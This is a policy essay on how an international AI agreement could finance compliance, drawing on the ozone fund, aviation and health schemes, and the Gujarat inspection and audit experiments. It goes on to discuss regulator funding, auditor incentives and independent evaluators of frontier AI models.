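The most plausible view for now is that the fund sped up compliance and made it possible in some countries that lacked money or staff. Chayes and Chayes describe developing countries that could not report their CFC use without technical help, which supports this view. It is not known how much of the result is due to the fund. An AI agreement without trade restrictions or good substitutes would probably get less compliance for the same money.

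### The same calculation for a data centre

If an agreement required the operator of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips to install monitoring, a fund could work out the incremental cost in much the same way as for the factory. The figures here are assumptions.

| Item | Full cost | Already planned, or saved | Incremental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment that records how the chips are used | $4 million | $1 million for logging that the operator had planned | $3 million |
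| Four staff for three years, at $200,000 each a year | $2.4 million | $0.9 million, because better records expose faults sooner | $1.5 million |
| 48 hours of downtime, at $2 per chip per hour | $0.96 million | $0.48 million, because half falls within planned maintenance | $0.48 million |
| Total | $7.36 million | $2.38 million | $4.98 million |

If the fund had a ceiling of $450 per chip, the grant would be $4.5 million. The full costs are fairly easy to check against supplier quotes, payroll records, and the hourly prices cloud companies charge to rent chips. The third column is harder to check because it depends on the operator's plans.

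The three-year limit on staff costs follows the ozone fund's practice of paying recurring costs only during a transition period. A factory has done most of what compliance requires once it has changed its refrigerant, but a data centre needs monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts. From the fourth year, this operator would pay about $500,000 a year itself. A large cloud company could easily afford that, but a university might switch off the monitoring equipment to save money.

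A model that a developer is not allowed to train is much harder to price. The ozone fund offers a precedent for covering lost income, since it may pay HFC producers for lost profit when a plant closes. But a chemical plant's lost profit can be estimated from years of sales records, which an untrained model doesn't have. The developer might claim a one-in-ten chance of earning $5 billion from the model, an expected loss of $500 million. If the true chance was one in fifty, the expected loss was only $100 million. No auditor could tell which figure was right, and either would be far larger than the whole bill for monitoring.

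The expected cost of exposing a trade secret depends on equally uncertain probabilities. If a leak during an inspection would cost a developer $2 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year at a 1% annual risk and $2 million at 0.1%. A fund would do better to pay for safeguards, such as a secure room where inspectors can read records but not copy them. Such a room makes a leak less likely, and the fund can get a quote for it.

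### Where ozone and AI differ

The ozone fund usually pays companies to make the same product in a different way, so a converted factory still has air conditioners to sell. A developer that gives up a training run may have nothing similar to sell, so a one-off grant would not restore its income. The ozone rule therefore fits agreements that require monitoring, testing or security much better than agreements that limit what developers may train.

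The ozone fund also has a good unit of measurement. A kilogram of a particular HFC has the same effect on the climate whoever releases it, so the fund can pay by the kilogram and know what benefit it is buying. The risk from an AI chip depends on its use, since it may be idle or helping to train a dangerous model. A fund that paid by the chip would favour the data centres that are cheapest to monitor, which may not be the ones where monitoring matters most.

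Cut-off dates would also cause problems. The ozone fund does not pay to convert factories built after a set date, so that nobody builds one to get a grant. If AI computing capacity doubled every year, a cut-off date three years in the past would exclude seven-eighths of it. A later date would include more chips but reward companies that had expanded after they heard about the fund. It would probably be simpler to make monitoring a condition of building new data centres and reserve the grants for existing ones.

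The division between donors and recipients would be the hardest part to copy. China is an Article 5 party and can receive money from the ozone fund, while the United States can only contribute. Under the same rule for AI, American taxpayers would help Chinese companies install monitoring while American companies paid for their own, which Congress would be unlikely to accept. Under the deduction for foreign ownership, a data centre in Kenya that belonged entirely to an American company would get nothing, even if Kenya could not comply without the company's cooperation. An AI fund would need its own definition of who qualifies for help, perhaps based on the operator's ability to pay as well as the country's.

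### Inflated baselines and how to check them

In the ozone regime, countries as well as companies can gain by misstating their starting point. For most developing countries, the HFC baseline is average use in 2020–2022 plus 65% of the country's earlier HCFC baseline. A country that imports extra HFCs in those years and stores them starts its cuts from a higher level.

Even without such tricks, the baseline can be well above what a country uses. Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of HFCs and the HCFC part adds 400. Its baseline is then 1,400 tonnes, and after a 10% cut it may still use 1,260, which is more than it uses now. But someone who estimated its needs from the baseline would budget $714,000 for a cut of 140 tonnes, at $5.10 per kilogram, the ceiling for servicing equipment in countries of this size.

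Donors raised this problem in July 2026, when Canada, Japan, the EU and the United States wanted TEAP to use actual consumption, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. TEAP answered that the parties had instructed it to start from the baseline. The donors' concern is reasonable, but use in a growing economy may rise towards the limit, and the country will then need to make real cuts.

The fund's rules contain several checks:

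- The cut-off date is the first day of the baseline years. A factory built during those years can raise its country's baseline, but it can't get a grant for conversion.
- A country with a large servicing sector has to show that it needs the amount it requests to reach its target, and the fund subtracts what it has already paid for from the country's remaining eligible use.
- The higher ceiling for small firms depends on the whole company's use of HFCs. Companies that make more than 40,000 units a year or belong partly to a multinational don't qualify, so a large manufacturer can't present one production line as a small firm.
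- Small countries' fixed sums do not depend on their bills, which removes the reason to exaggerate them.

However, fixed sums can reward countries for overstating their use. A country that used 199 tonnes for servicing in its baseline years gets $190,000, while one that used 200 tonnes gets $325,000, so reporting one extra tonne can add $135,000 to the grant. The agencies that help write the proposals may not object to a high figure, since their fee is a percentage of the grant.

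Scientists can check countries' reports independently of any government by measuring gases in the atmosphere. For HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22, they have found more than reported emissions account for. The measurements do not always show which country is responsible, and in November 2026 the parties failed to agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. AI training leaves no comparable trace in the air. Electricity use and chip sales offer some clues, but neither shows what a data centre is computing.

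An AI fund would therefore depend more on paperwork. The operator in the example could cancel its planned $1 million of logging and claim the full $4 million for equipment. To prevent this, the fund could ask for audited accounts and purchase orders from before the negotiations began, or deduct what similar operators normally spend on logging. The second method makes cancellation pointless, because the deduction stays the same whatever the operator planned. But it needs enough similar operators for a fair average, and only a few companies run the largest data centres.

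## Funding national regulators

A compliance fund can use audited accounts and purchase orders only if someone in the operator's country, usually at a national regulator, has the authority to demand them and the skill to read them. Regulators are cheap compared with the changes they oversee. Since 1992 the ozone fund has approved about $210 million for national ozone offices, around 5% of its total approvals, according to TEAP. An AI agreement would probably need to spend a larger share on regulators, because many of its duties would involve testing, reporting and inspection rather than new factory equipment.

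### From a weakness to a work plan

Before a fund pays to strengthen a regulator, it needs a list of what the regulator lacks and what each item would cost. An assessor compares the regulator's capabilities with the duties in the agreement and records the gaps. The government and the fund then rank the gaps, and the fund pays to close the most urgent ones. After two or three years, the assessor repeats the assessment.

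The table shows the result for an invented small state that has no large AI developers. The costs are assumptions.

| What the assessor finds | What the grant buys | Three-year cost | Test on the return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law obliges companies to report AI incidents | A legal drafter and a public consultation | $150,000 | The law is in force |
| Warnings from abroad reach an unattended mailbox | Two officers, with night cover from a neighbouring state | $450,000 | A test warning gets a competent answer within 12 hours |
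| Nobody can interpret a developer's safety tests | Access to a regional testing office | $300,000 | Staff find the errors that the assessor has planted in a sample report |
| The state has no computing cluster for its own tests | Nothing in this round | $0 | None |

The law comes first because the officers can't demand reports without it. The cluster gets no funding because the state has nobody who could use it. The return tests measure what the office can do. Counting training courses or laptops would be easier, but an office can have plenty of both and still miss a warning.

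The assessor should have no share in the grant, unlike the agencies that help write ozone proposals, whose fees rise with the size of the grant. Assessments also have to stay cheap. TEAP pointed out in 2023 that the first instalment proposed for small countries' HFC plans was close to what those countries had received for writing the plans alone (TEAP 2026). A fund with dozens of small recipients would do better to use one standard checklist than to commission a new study each time.

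### Four ways of deciding who gets help

Several international schemes already fund weak regulators or related public bodies. They differ mostly in what a state must do, or fail to do, before it gets help.

| Scheme | What triggers help | Typical sum | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone offices | A developing-country party reports on its last grant and applies for the next | At least $60,000 a year | No natural end to the payments |
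| Trade Facilitation Agreement | The state declares that it needs help with a particular duty | Up to $30,000 to prepare a project and $200,000 to carry it out, from the World Trade Organization's own facility | No particular donor has to pay |
| Aviation safety audits | Auditors find that the regulator falls short | No standard sum | A bad result does not bring money with it |
| Health evaluations and the Pandemic Fund | The state wins a competition for grants | Up to $25 million for one country | Far more requests than money |

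Ozone grants are small and steady. About 146 recipients have shared $210 million over 34 years, or about $42,000 per country per year, which is enough for one or two officers in many countries. The Multilateral Fund's committee has raised the grants three times, by 30%, 28% and 38%, to 2.3 times their original level. American consumer prices have risen by roughly the same factor since 1992, so the grants have grown little in real terms, though ozone offices now manage HFCs as well as the older chemicals. Since 2022 each renewal has lasted three years instead of two, and countries report on the last grant and request the next one in a single form.

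Some of the clearest evidence on what such offices achieve comes from former communist countries that could not use the fund, where the Global Environment Facility (GEF) paid for ozone work instead. *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP/GEF project "Continued Institutional Strengthening Support for CEITs"* (Smirnov, 2014) examined a grant of $835,000 for ozone offices in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The four countries' combined use of ozone-damaging chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does, fell from 138 tonnes in 2009 to 30 tonnes in 2012. Three of the offices also reported reliable data on time, while Azerbaijan's struggled to do so. The fall in chemical use was large for such a small grant, but the evaluation had no comparison group and the governments also passed new laws in these years, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the offices.

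The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets states say where they need help. Under its Trade Facilitation Agreement, which took effect in 2017, members simplify their customs procedures. A developing country sorts its duties into three categories. It carries out category A duties at once, or within a year if it is one of the poorest countries. Category B duties start after a delay that the country chooses. Category C duties require both a delay and outside help, and a country that still lacks the capacity when they fall due does not have to act until it has it. By the mid-2020s, the starting dates that members had notified had passed for about four-fifths of all commitments. No inspector confirms that members do what they have notified. Donors promise help only on "mutually agreed terms", so a country can put a duty in category C and never find a donor. The WTO's own facility is meant as a last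 resort for such countries.

Since 1999, auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, have checked whether each state's aviation authority has the necessary laws, inspectors and procedures. They summarise the result as a percentage, and the world average rose from a little over 60% in 2013 to just under 70% a decade later. Qualified technical staff have long been one of the weakest areas, which is a bad sign for AI, where such people are even scarcer.

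A serious safety finding can quickly hurt a country's airlines. In 2015 Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and that June ICAO published a formal safety warning about Thailand. The government set up a new regulator and hired British experts to help recheck its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017. Thailand could afford this, but a poorer state with the same finding has to look for a donor, because ICAO's own safety fund depends on donations.

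In health, the outside check is voluntary. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its joint external evaluations in 2016. Visiting experts and national officials score about 50 indicators from 1 to 5, on areas such as laboratories and emergency staffing. The country then writes an action plan to address the gaps, which it can use to apply to the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank since 2022. The fund's first round gave 19 grants worth $338 million in total, although countries had asked for more than $2.5 billion. Most applicants got nothing, however well they had documented their weaknesses. It is too early to know how much the grants have achieved. High scores can also be misleading, because laboratories and plans are of limited use when political leaders ignore them. The United States did well in its 2016 evaluation and then had one of the highest COVID-19 death tolls in the world.

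The most promising way to fund AI regulators is probably to combine a small permanent grant for every eligible regulator, as in the ozone regime, with larger grants to fill gaps that outside auditors have found, as in aviation. Ho and colleagues list ICAO among their models for a body that would set AI standards and help states apply them. But ICAO's auditors work from detailed standards that states have developed over decades, and there is no similar agreement yet on what counts as a competent evaluation of an AI model. Early AI audits would have to focus on simpler questions, such as whether the regulator has legal powers and whether anyone answers its emergency line.

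### Why doubling inspections achieved little

A fund could also pay a regulator to do more of what it already does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested this with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. The sample was 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network behind the study. The researchers randomly chose some of the plants for extra inspections, to bring each plant up to the number the rules prescribe. The regulator's own teams, each with an engineer and a scientist, made the visits but could not choose which plants got the extra ones.

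In the experiment, inspections more than doubled, and the chosen plants were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking pollution standards. But Duflo and colleagues found that compliance rose only slightly and average pollution hardly changed. In an earlier version of the paper, they also report that the regulator was no more likely to identify extreme polluters.

The likely reason is that the extra visits were random and mostly reached plants with less to fix. When the regulator chose its own targets, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the average inspection in the experimental group cost a plant about half as much as one in the comparison group, because it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator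 assigned cut pollution three times more than the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model of the regulator's behaviour, not directly from the experiment. The regulator still knew little about which plants were polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

An AI fund that paid regulators per inspection could easily repeat this result. Suppose a country has 200 data centres, ten of them are seriously breaking the rules, and the regulator can afford 20 visits a year. If it chooses sites at random, it will find one offender on average. If electricity and chip-sales records narrow the search to 40 sites that include eight of the offenders, it will find an average of four with the same 20 visits. Even if buying and analysing the records costs as much as ten visits, the regulator can make ten more and find an average of two offenders,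 twice as many as with 20 random visits.

A fund should pay for information before it pays for a large number of visits. AI regulators may need this information even more than pollution inspectors do, because they have no equivalent of smoke to measure. The regulator should still make some visits at random, because its records may point to the wrong sites and operators who know how it chooses sites can avoid being chosen.

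### What different AI regulators would need

The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) sorts countries into five tiers of AI capacity, from those with almost no AI expertise to those that build the most advanced models. It reports that 59% of member states, and 84% of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. Training for regulators is one of many items it lists, along with computing power, data and general skills. The tiers would be a poor guide to funding regulators, because they mostly describe how well a country can build and use AI. A country near the bottom can still host a foreign company's enormous data centre, and the testing body in a top-tier country can be very small.

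A small state without big AI developers or data centres mainly needs to hear about dangers and act on them. It needs a law that lets it demand information from companies that sell AI services there, an officer other countries can contact, and a link to the teams that protect its hospitals, banks and power grid. Its staff should understand a foreign testing institute's report well enough to decide whether to restrict a product, but they don't need to repeat the tests. Two to four people could do most of this.

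A state that hosts large data centres needs many more. If it has 30 sites and inspects each one twice a year, it makes 60 visits a year. If each visit takes three inspectors two weeks, including preparation and the report, the visits require 360 weeks of work, or nine full-time inspectors working 40 weeks a year. With four analysts to read the sites' records between visits, the regulator has 13 specialists. At the $300,000 per specialist assumed earlier, they would cost $3.9 million a year, excluding secure rooms, software and legal advice. A middle-income country would pay less in wages, but the best candidates could take jobs abroad or with the operators.

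The host country's regulator also protects people elsewhere, since a model trained in one country can cause harm in any other. This is a good argument for international funding, but it is much weaker when the host is rich. Rich countries should normally pay for their own inspectors.

### A national office or a shared one

Small states pay more for regulation relative to their size. TEAP compared the HFC plans of one country from each of seven size groups. Basic systems, such as import licensing and customs rules, cost $58,500 in the smallest country and $120,100 in the largest, although the largest used at least seven times as much HFC for servicing equipment. These systems took up between a third and almost two-thirds of the first-stage grant. The figures are rough because there was only one country per group, but the pattern is expected, since a customs rule takes about as long to write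 for a small market as for a large one.

Emergency cover for AI incidents would cost less if states shared it. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes about five employees, once holidays and training are included. At $60,000 each, that is $300,000 a year for one state, or $3 million for ten states that each run their own cover. A shared office with two people always on duty would need about ten employees and cost $600,000 a year. The second person would also make it easier to cover several languages.

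Legal powers are harder to share. A regional office usually cannot fine a company or enter a building in a member state, and few governments would let a neighbour's official inspect a sensitive data centre. In aviation, small Pacific island states compromise by sharing inspectors through a regional safety office while each state keeps legal authority over its own airlines. AI regulators could do the same, with one or two officers in each capital signing the orders and a regional team doing most of the technical work.

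The ozone regime also funds both national offices and shared services. TEAP expects the national offices to need $44.9 million in 2027–2029, and the UN programme that advises them and runs their regional networks to need almost as much, $39.4 million. Ozone officers use the networks to exchange information on new refrigerants, illegal trade and recent decisions.

The members of a regional scheme should have similar needs. Smirnov doubted that one project should have covered the four former Soviet states, because they differed so much, and noted that running it was sometimes burdensome. A shared AI scheme would make little sense for a country with 30 large data centres and nine neighbours with none, because inspections in that one country would take up most of the team's time.

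### Training, pay and staff who leave

Donors tend to like training because it has a clear price and an end date, but it helps only while the trained people stay. Smirnov found that pay from the state budget was too low to keep competent ozone officers, and recommended adding to their salaries from other sources, which Uzbekistan was already doing successfully. Because of turnover, some offices had also lost project records by the time the evaluation began, along with the employees who had kept them.

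A pay supplement does not necessarily pay for itself. For example, a regulator might want to keep ten specialists for three years, with each new one costing $30,000 to train. If 40% leave every year, it has to train 18 people in total, at a cost of $540,000. If a supplement cuts departures to 15%, it trains 13 on average, for $390,000. The $150,000 saved would cover a supplement of only $5,000 per person per year, which is probably too little to keep an AI specialist with an offer from a leading laboratory.

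The fund would therefore have to justify a larger supplement by showing that experienced staff do better work. It has a good case in licensing and inspection, where a beginner may miss things that a veteran would notice. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, far above normal civil-service pay. If a poorer government did the same with foreign money, its other officials might resent it, and the government would have to cut the salaries when the money stopped.

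A regulator could also accept that specialists will leave and plan for it. The fund could pay for two-year posts, or for evaluators on loan from a larger institute, and require these specialists to write down their methods and train a permanent colleague. The permanent staff would then be lawyers, investigators and managers, whom laboratories are less likely to poach. This arrangement suits small regulators best, but a host state needs at least a few technical staff of its own, because an operator may refuse to open its systems to somebody on loan from a foreign government.

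Equipment also needs to be replaced. In the four countries Smirnov studied, many of the portable gas analysers that earlier projects had given to customs officers no longer worked, and the rest were badly out of date. AI testing tools would probably need replacing even sooner, so a grant for them should cover replacements.

### When grants end, and when they never do

The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Annual Report on Impact* (2009) found that in some countries the ozone office stopped working once GEF support ended. Those governments were then less able to deal with remaining problems such as illegal trade. Countries that joined the European Union did better, because accession pushed them to keep updating their laws. An AI agreement would at first have little lasting pressure of this kind from outside its grants.

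Donors often try to avoid a sudden end to funding by asking the recipient to pay a growing share. This failed in the four former Soviet states. The plan included $408,000 from other sources, mostly from the budget of a regional network, but only about $56,000 had been recorded by the end. The project also suffered from delays. Work started two to three years late because UNEP, which managed the grant, changed its type of contract and reorganised itself. In Azerbaijan and Uzbekistan, the project was shortened from 30 months to 19 or 20.

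Developing countries' ozone offices have been more secure because their fund keeps renewing the grants, but after more than 30 years the grants look more like a permanent subsidy than temporary help. That may be acceptable for a small state's AI office, since $60,000 a year is a low price for having someone to answer warnings. A large host state could instead charge data-centre operators inspection fees, as many aviation authorities charge airlines, and the fund could reduce its grant as the fees came in.

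Permanent help also creates moral hazard. If a state's category C duties begin only when it has the capacity to meet them, it can delay them by putting off building that capacity. The WTO makes such delay visible and progressively harder. Each country has to announce a date for every category C duty. It can extend the date once without permission, by up to 18 months, or three years for the poorest countries. After that it has to explain itself to a committee of members, and if it still claims to lack capacity, independent experts can examine the claim. The ozone fund went further in 2004 by raising the smallest countries' grants only if they had a full-time ozone officer and a licensing system for imports.

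An AI agreement could borrow both ideas but would need delays shorter than three years, because AI testing methods can become outdated within months. Inexpensive and urgent duties, such as naming a contact point and passing on incident reports, should apply to all countries from the first day. Only duties that require scarce staff or expensive equipment should be postponed until countries receive help.

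Donors may also fund their own concerns and neglect the recipient's needs. Rich states would probably want monitors in foreign data centres, while many recipients would prefer help with fraud, faulty public services or access to AI itself. A recipient that does not share the donor's aims can take the money and undermine the work. The four former Soviet governments accepted grants for ozone offices while cutting business inspections, including checks on the use of ozone-damaging chemicals, to encourage growth.

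The usual remedy is for donors and recipients to share control of the money. The Pandemic Fund's board has nine seats for donor governments and nine for governments that may receive grants, and the ozone fund's committee is also evenly divided. The WTO goes further in one respect by letting the recipient choose which duties need support. For AI, donors and recipients could agree on a short list of duties that every regulator must meet, and each recipient could then decide which of its remaining gaps to close first. Donors would still have some influence because they could refuse to refill the fund, but they could not direct each grant towards their own priorities.

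## Paying for audits and rewarding quality control

A regulator with a dozen specialists will have to leave much of the checking to outside auditors. The audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose a client. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They see a similar risk in AI, where many assessors are small organisations that could easily become dependent on the developers they assess. Assessors may also own shares in a developer or hope to work there later.

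A compliance fund could remove part of this conflict by paying the auditors itself. The best evidence that this works comes from Gujarat, where the team that studied extra inspections ran a second experiment at the same time.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit to the regulator. The plant hires a private firm, which visits in three seasons to measure water and air pollution. The rules limited each team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements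 they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 plants for it and left the other 240 under the old rules. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
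- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges did back-checks: they repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

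Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old rules and found that many of their audits were wrong. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, most of them only just. The back-checks found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report false compliance. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors. But auditors still placed 39% of the particle readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14% in that range.

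Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It rarely threatened to close a plant that was slightly over a limit, but when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power more than 70% of the time. Honest audits therefore exposed the worst polluters to the greatest risk of punishment. The size of the fall is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, at the edge of statistical significance.

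The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it for all the auditors in the new system at once. The parts also depend on each other. A plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still compete for clients by being lenient if they weren't randomly assigned. The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and a tentative estimate puts the benefits at $7,300.

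A fund would still face problems that the experiment avoided. The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether industry or the government would have kept paying. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to start colluding. Roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year under either system, so a fund would need some other way to deal with companies that avoid audits.

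### Paying for self-reported results

The Gujarat auditors earned the same whether or not a plant complied. Some funds instead pay governments for results that the governments report themselves. From 2000, Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, gave governments start-up money and then $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

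Gavi tried to protect itself against inflated reports with data-quality audits. Auditors visited a sample of districts and clinics, recounted the doses in the clinics' records and compared them with the official reports. A country normally had to show records for at least 80% of the reported doses to qualify for the reward. The audits could expose a ministry that inflated its clinics' figures, but not a clinic that recorded injections it never gave.

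In *The Lancet* in 2008, Stephen Lim and co-authors compared the official figures with household surveys and found that vaccination had risen much more slowly than governments claimed. Countries in the payment scheme had reported roughly twice as many additional vaccinated children as the surveys supported, so about half of the reward money paid for increases that did not appear in the survey data. Some of the gap may have been honest error, since poor records and outdated population figures also distort the counts.

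The over-reporting wasted money, but Gavi's support still did a lot of good. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* repeats its main analysis with household surveys, which governments had less opportunity to inflate. It estimates that the share of children with this vaccine rose by about 8 percentage points in countries eligible for Gavi's support, and the share with the measles vaccine by about 11.

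The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, ties its grants to agreed targets. Under the original system, a country's performance in the first two years determined its funding for the next three, according to *Indicators Measuring the Performance of Malaria Programs Supported by the Global Fund*. Countries that performed poorly could also receive their money late. *Making Performance-Based Funding Work for Health* reports that 75% of country programmes had reached their targets by 2007. That figure is hard to interpret because countries help to set the targets and can gain by setting them low.

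There is little evidence that tying money to targets improves performance. *Health technology assessments as a mechanism for increased value for money* finds that the Global Fund's payments largely followed performance, but well-run programmes would probably meet more targets under any system. *The Global Fund's paradigm of oversight, monitoring, and results in Mozambique* identifies only one earlier study of results-based grant management.

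A 2015 malaria grant to Solomon Islands handled the risk of missed targets better than most. *Eliminating again, for the last time* describes how the Global Fund paid directly for bed nets, drugs and tests, and released the rest of the grant only if the country met its targets. Poor results could therefore reduce the government's funding without interrupting patients' treatment. An AI fund could copy this by paying for a country's incident-response office in advance and withholding only a bonus until results are confirmed.

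A fund should avoid copying Gavi's original scheme. If it paid a party $50,000 for each AI model the party said it had tested, the party could report tests that nobody had run, or run only the cheapest ones. An independent tester would have to repeat some of the tests on the models themselves, because checking the paperwork would have the same weakness as Gavi's recounts.

### How large the penalty for a false report must be

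An evaluator has a reason to be honest when it expects to lose more from a false report than it gains. Let G be the gain, including the work it skips and any favours from the developer. Let q be the chance of a back-check and d the chance that a back-check exposes a false report. If that happens, the evaluator loses its accuracy bonus, b, and the profit it would have made from future work, V. Honesty pays if

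q × d × (b + V) ≥ G.

Suppose an evaluator gains $200,000 from a false report but loses future work worth $600,000 if exposed, and a back-check exposes 80% of false reports. With a 20% chance of a back-check and no bonus, the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 × $600,000 = $96,000, which is less than the gain from lying. To deter false reports, the fund can raise the bonus or do more back-checks. The last column below assumes that each back-check costs $300,000 and that the bonus is added to the normal fee.

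| Chance of a back-check | Expected loss without a bonus | Bonus needed | Average cost to the fund per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $48,000 | $1,900,000 | $1,930,000 |
| 20% | $96,000 | $650,000 | $710,000 |
| 30% | $144,000 | $233,000 | $323,000 |
| 40% | $192,000 | $25,000 | $145,000 |
| 50% | $240,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

As with inspections of parties, more checking is much cheaper than larger payments. Above a back-check rate of about 42%, the fund needs no bonus, so further back-checks only add to the cost. A fund could also finance bonuses by paying inaccurate evaluators less, as the Gujarat pool did, but a small organisation might not survive a large pay cut after one bad result.

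An honest evaluator can also fail a back-check, because two competent teams may get different results from the same AI model. If honest evaluators fail 20% of back-checks, a back-check is only 60 percentage points more likely to punish a liar than an honest evaluator. At a 30% back-check rate, the bonus needed rises from $233,000 to about $511,000. Scoring evaluators on their average over many tests, as in Gujarat, would reduce the effect of bad luck.

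AI evaluators do far fewer audits than the Gujarat teams, which makes habitual lying harder to catch. If a team falsified all of its 15 audits in a year and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of at least one back-check would be 96%. For an evaluator that falsified all three of its evaluations in a year, it would be 49%. To raise that to 96%, the fund would have to back-check about two-thirds of the evaluator's evaluations.

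The gain from a false report could also be much larger in AI. A developer that stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from a delayed release could promise the evaluator a consulting contract that would earn it $5 million in profit. Even if a back-check were certain, the evaluator would need to have $6.25 million at stake, far more than a fund could sensibly offer as a bonus.

Banning such favours would be cheaper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, limits on the other services that auditors can sell to their clients, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. These rules reduce G, so the fund can use smaller bonuses and fewer back-checks.

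### Who pays AI evaluators now

Developers currently choose their own evaluators and set most of the terms. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors compensation, either in money or in free use of its models, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results. This policy prohibits paying directly for a good result, but OpenAI can still decide whom to invite again, and it reviews and approves what the assessors publish.

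The nonprofit METR takes no compensation for assessing the risks of AI models, though it accepts free access and computing credits from developers. This keeps its income independent of developers, but its work still depends on their cooperation.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first and will pay it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet.

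Anthropic's terms for METR are stricter. Evaluators must be independent of the developer, so they can't hold its shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't block METR's report, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few defined categories, such as user data and the design of Anthropic's models.

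OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, Transluce will run a six-week pilot, and Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If an evaluator might later sell itself to the company it assesses, it has a conflict of interest that no audit fee could outweigh.

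The access is also narrower than OpenAI promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not preapproved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

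Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

These pledges are voluntary, like the White House accord. The code of practice for the EU's AI Act goes further by setting out when developers need an independent assessment, but the developer still appoints the assessor.

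### What a central pool would change

Under an AI agreement, a central body could choose the evaluator and pay a fixed price from a pool financed by the compliance fund or by fees on developers. Developers could then no longer replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one, and nonprofits that refuse developers' money would have another source of income.

The agreement would have to specify which records, model versions and employees evaluators can see, and what a developer may remove from their reports, because a pool would not by itself give them better access. Apollo's terms usefully allow it to tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees said, and to explain how this limits its conclusions. A pool should pay evaluators the full fee even when they report such gaps, so that they have no financial reason to hide them.

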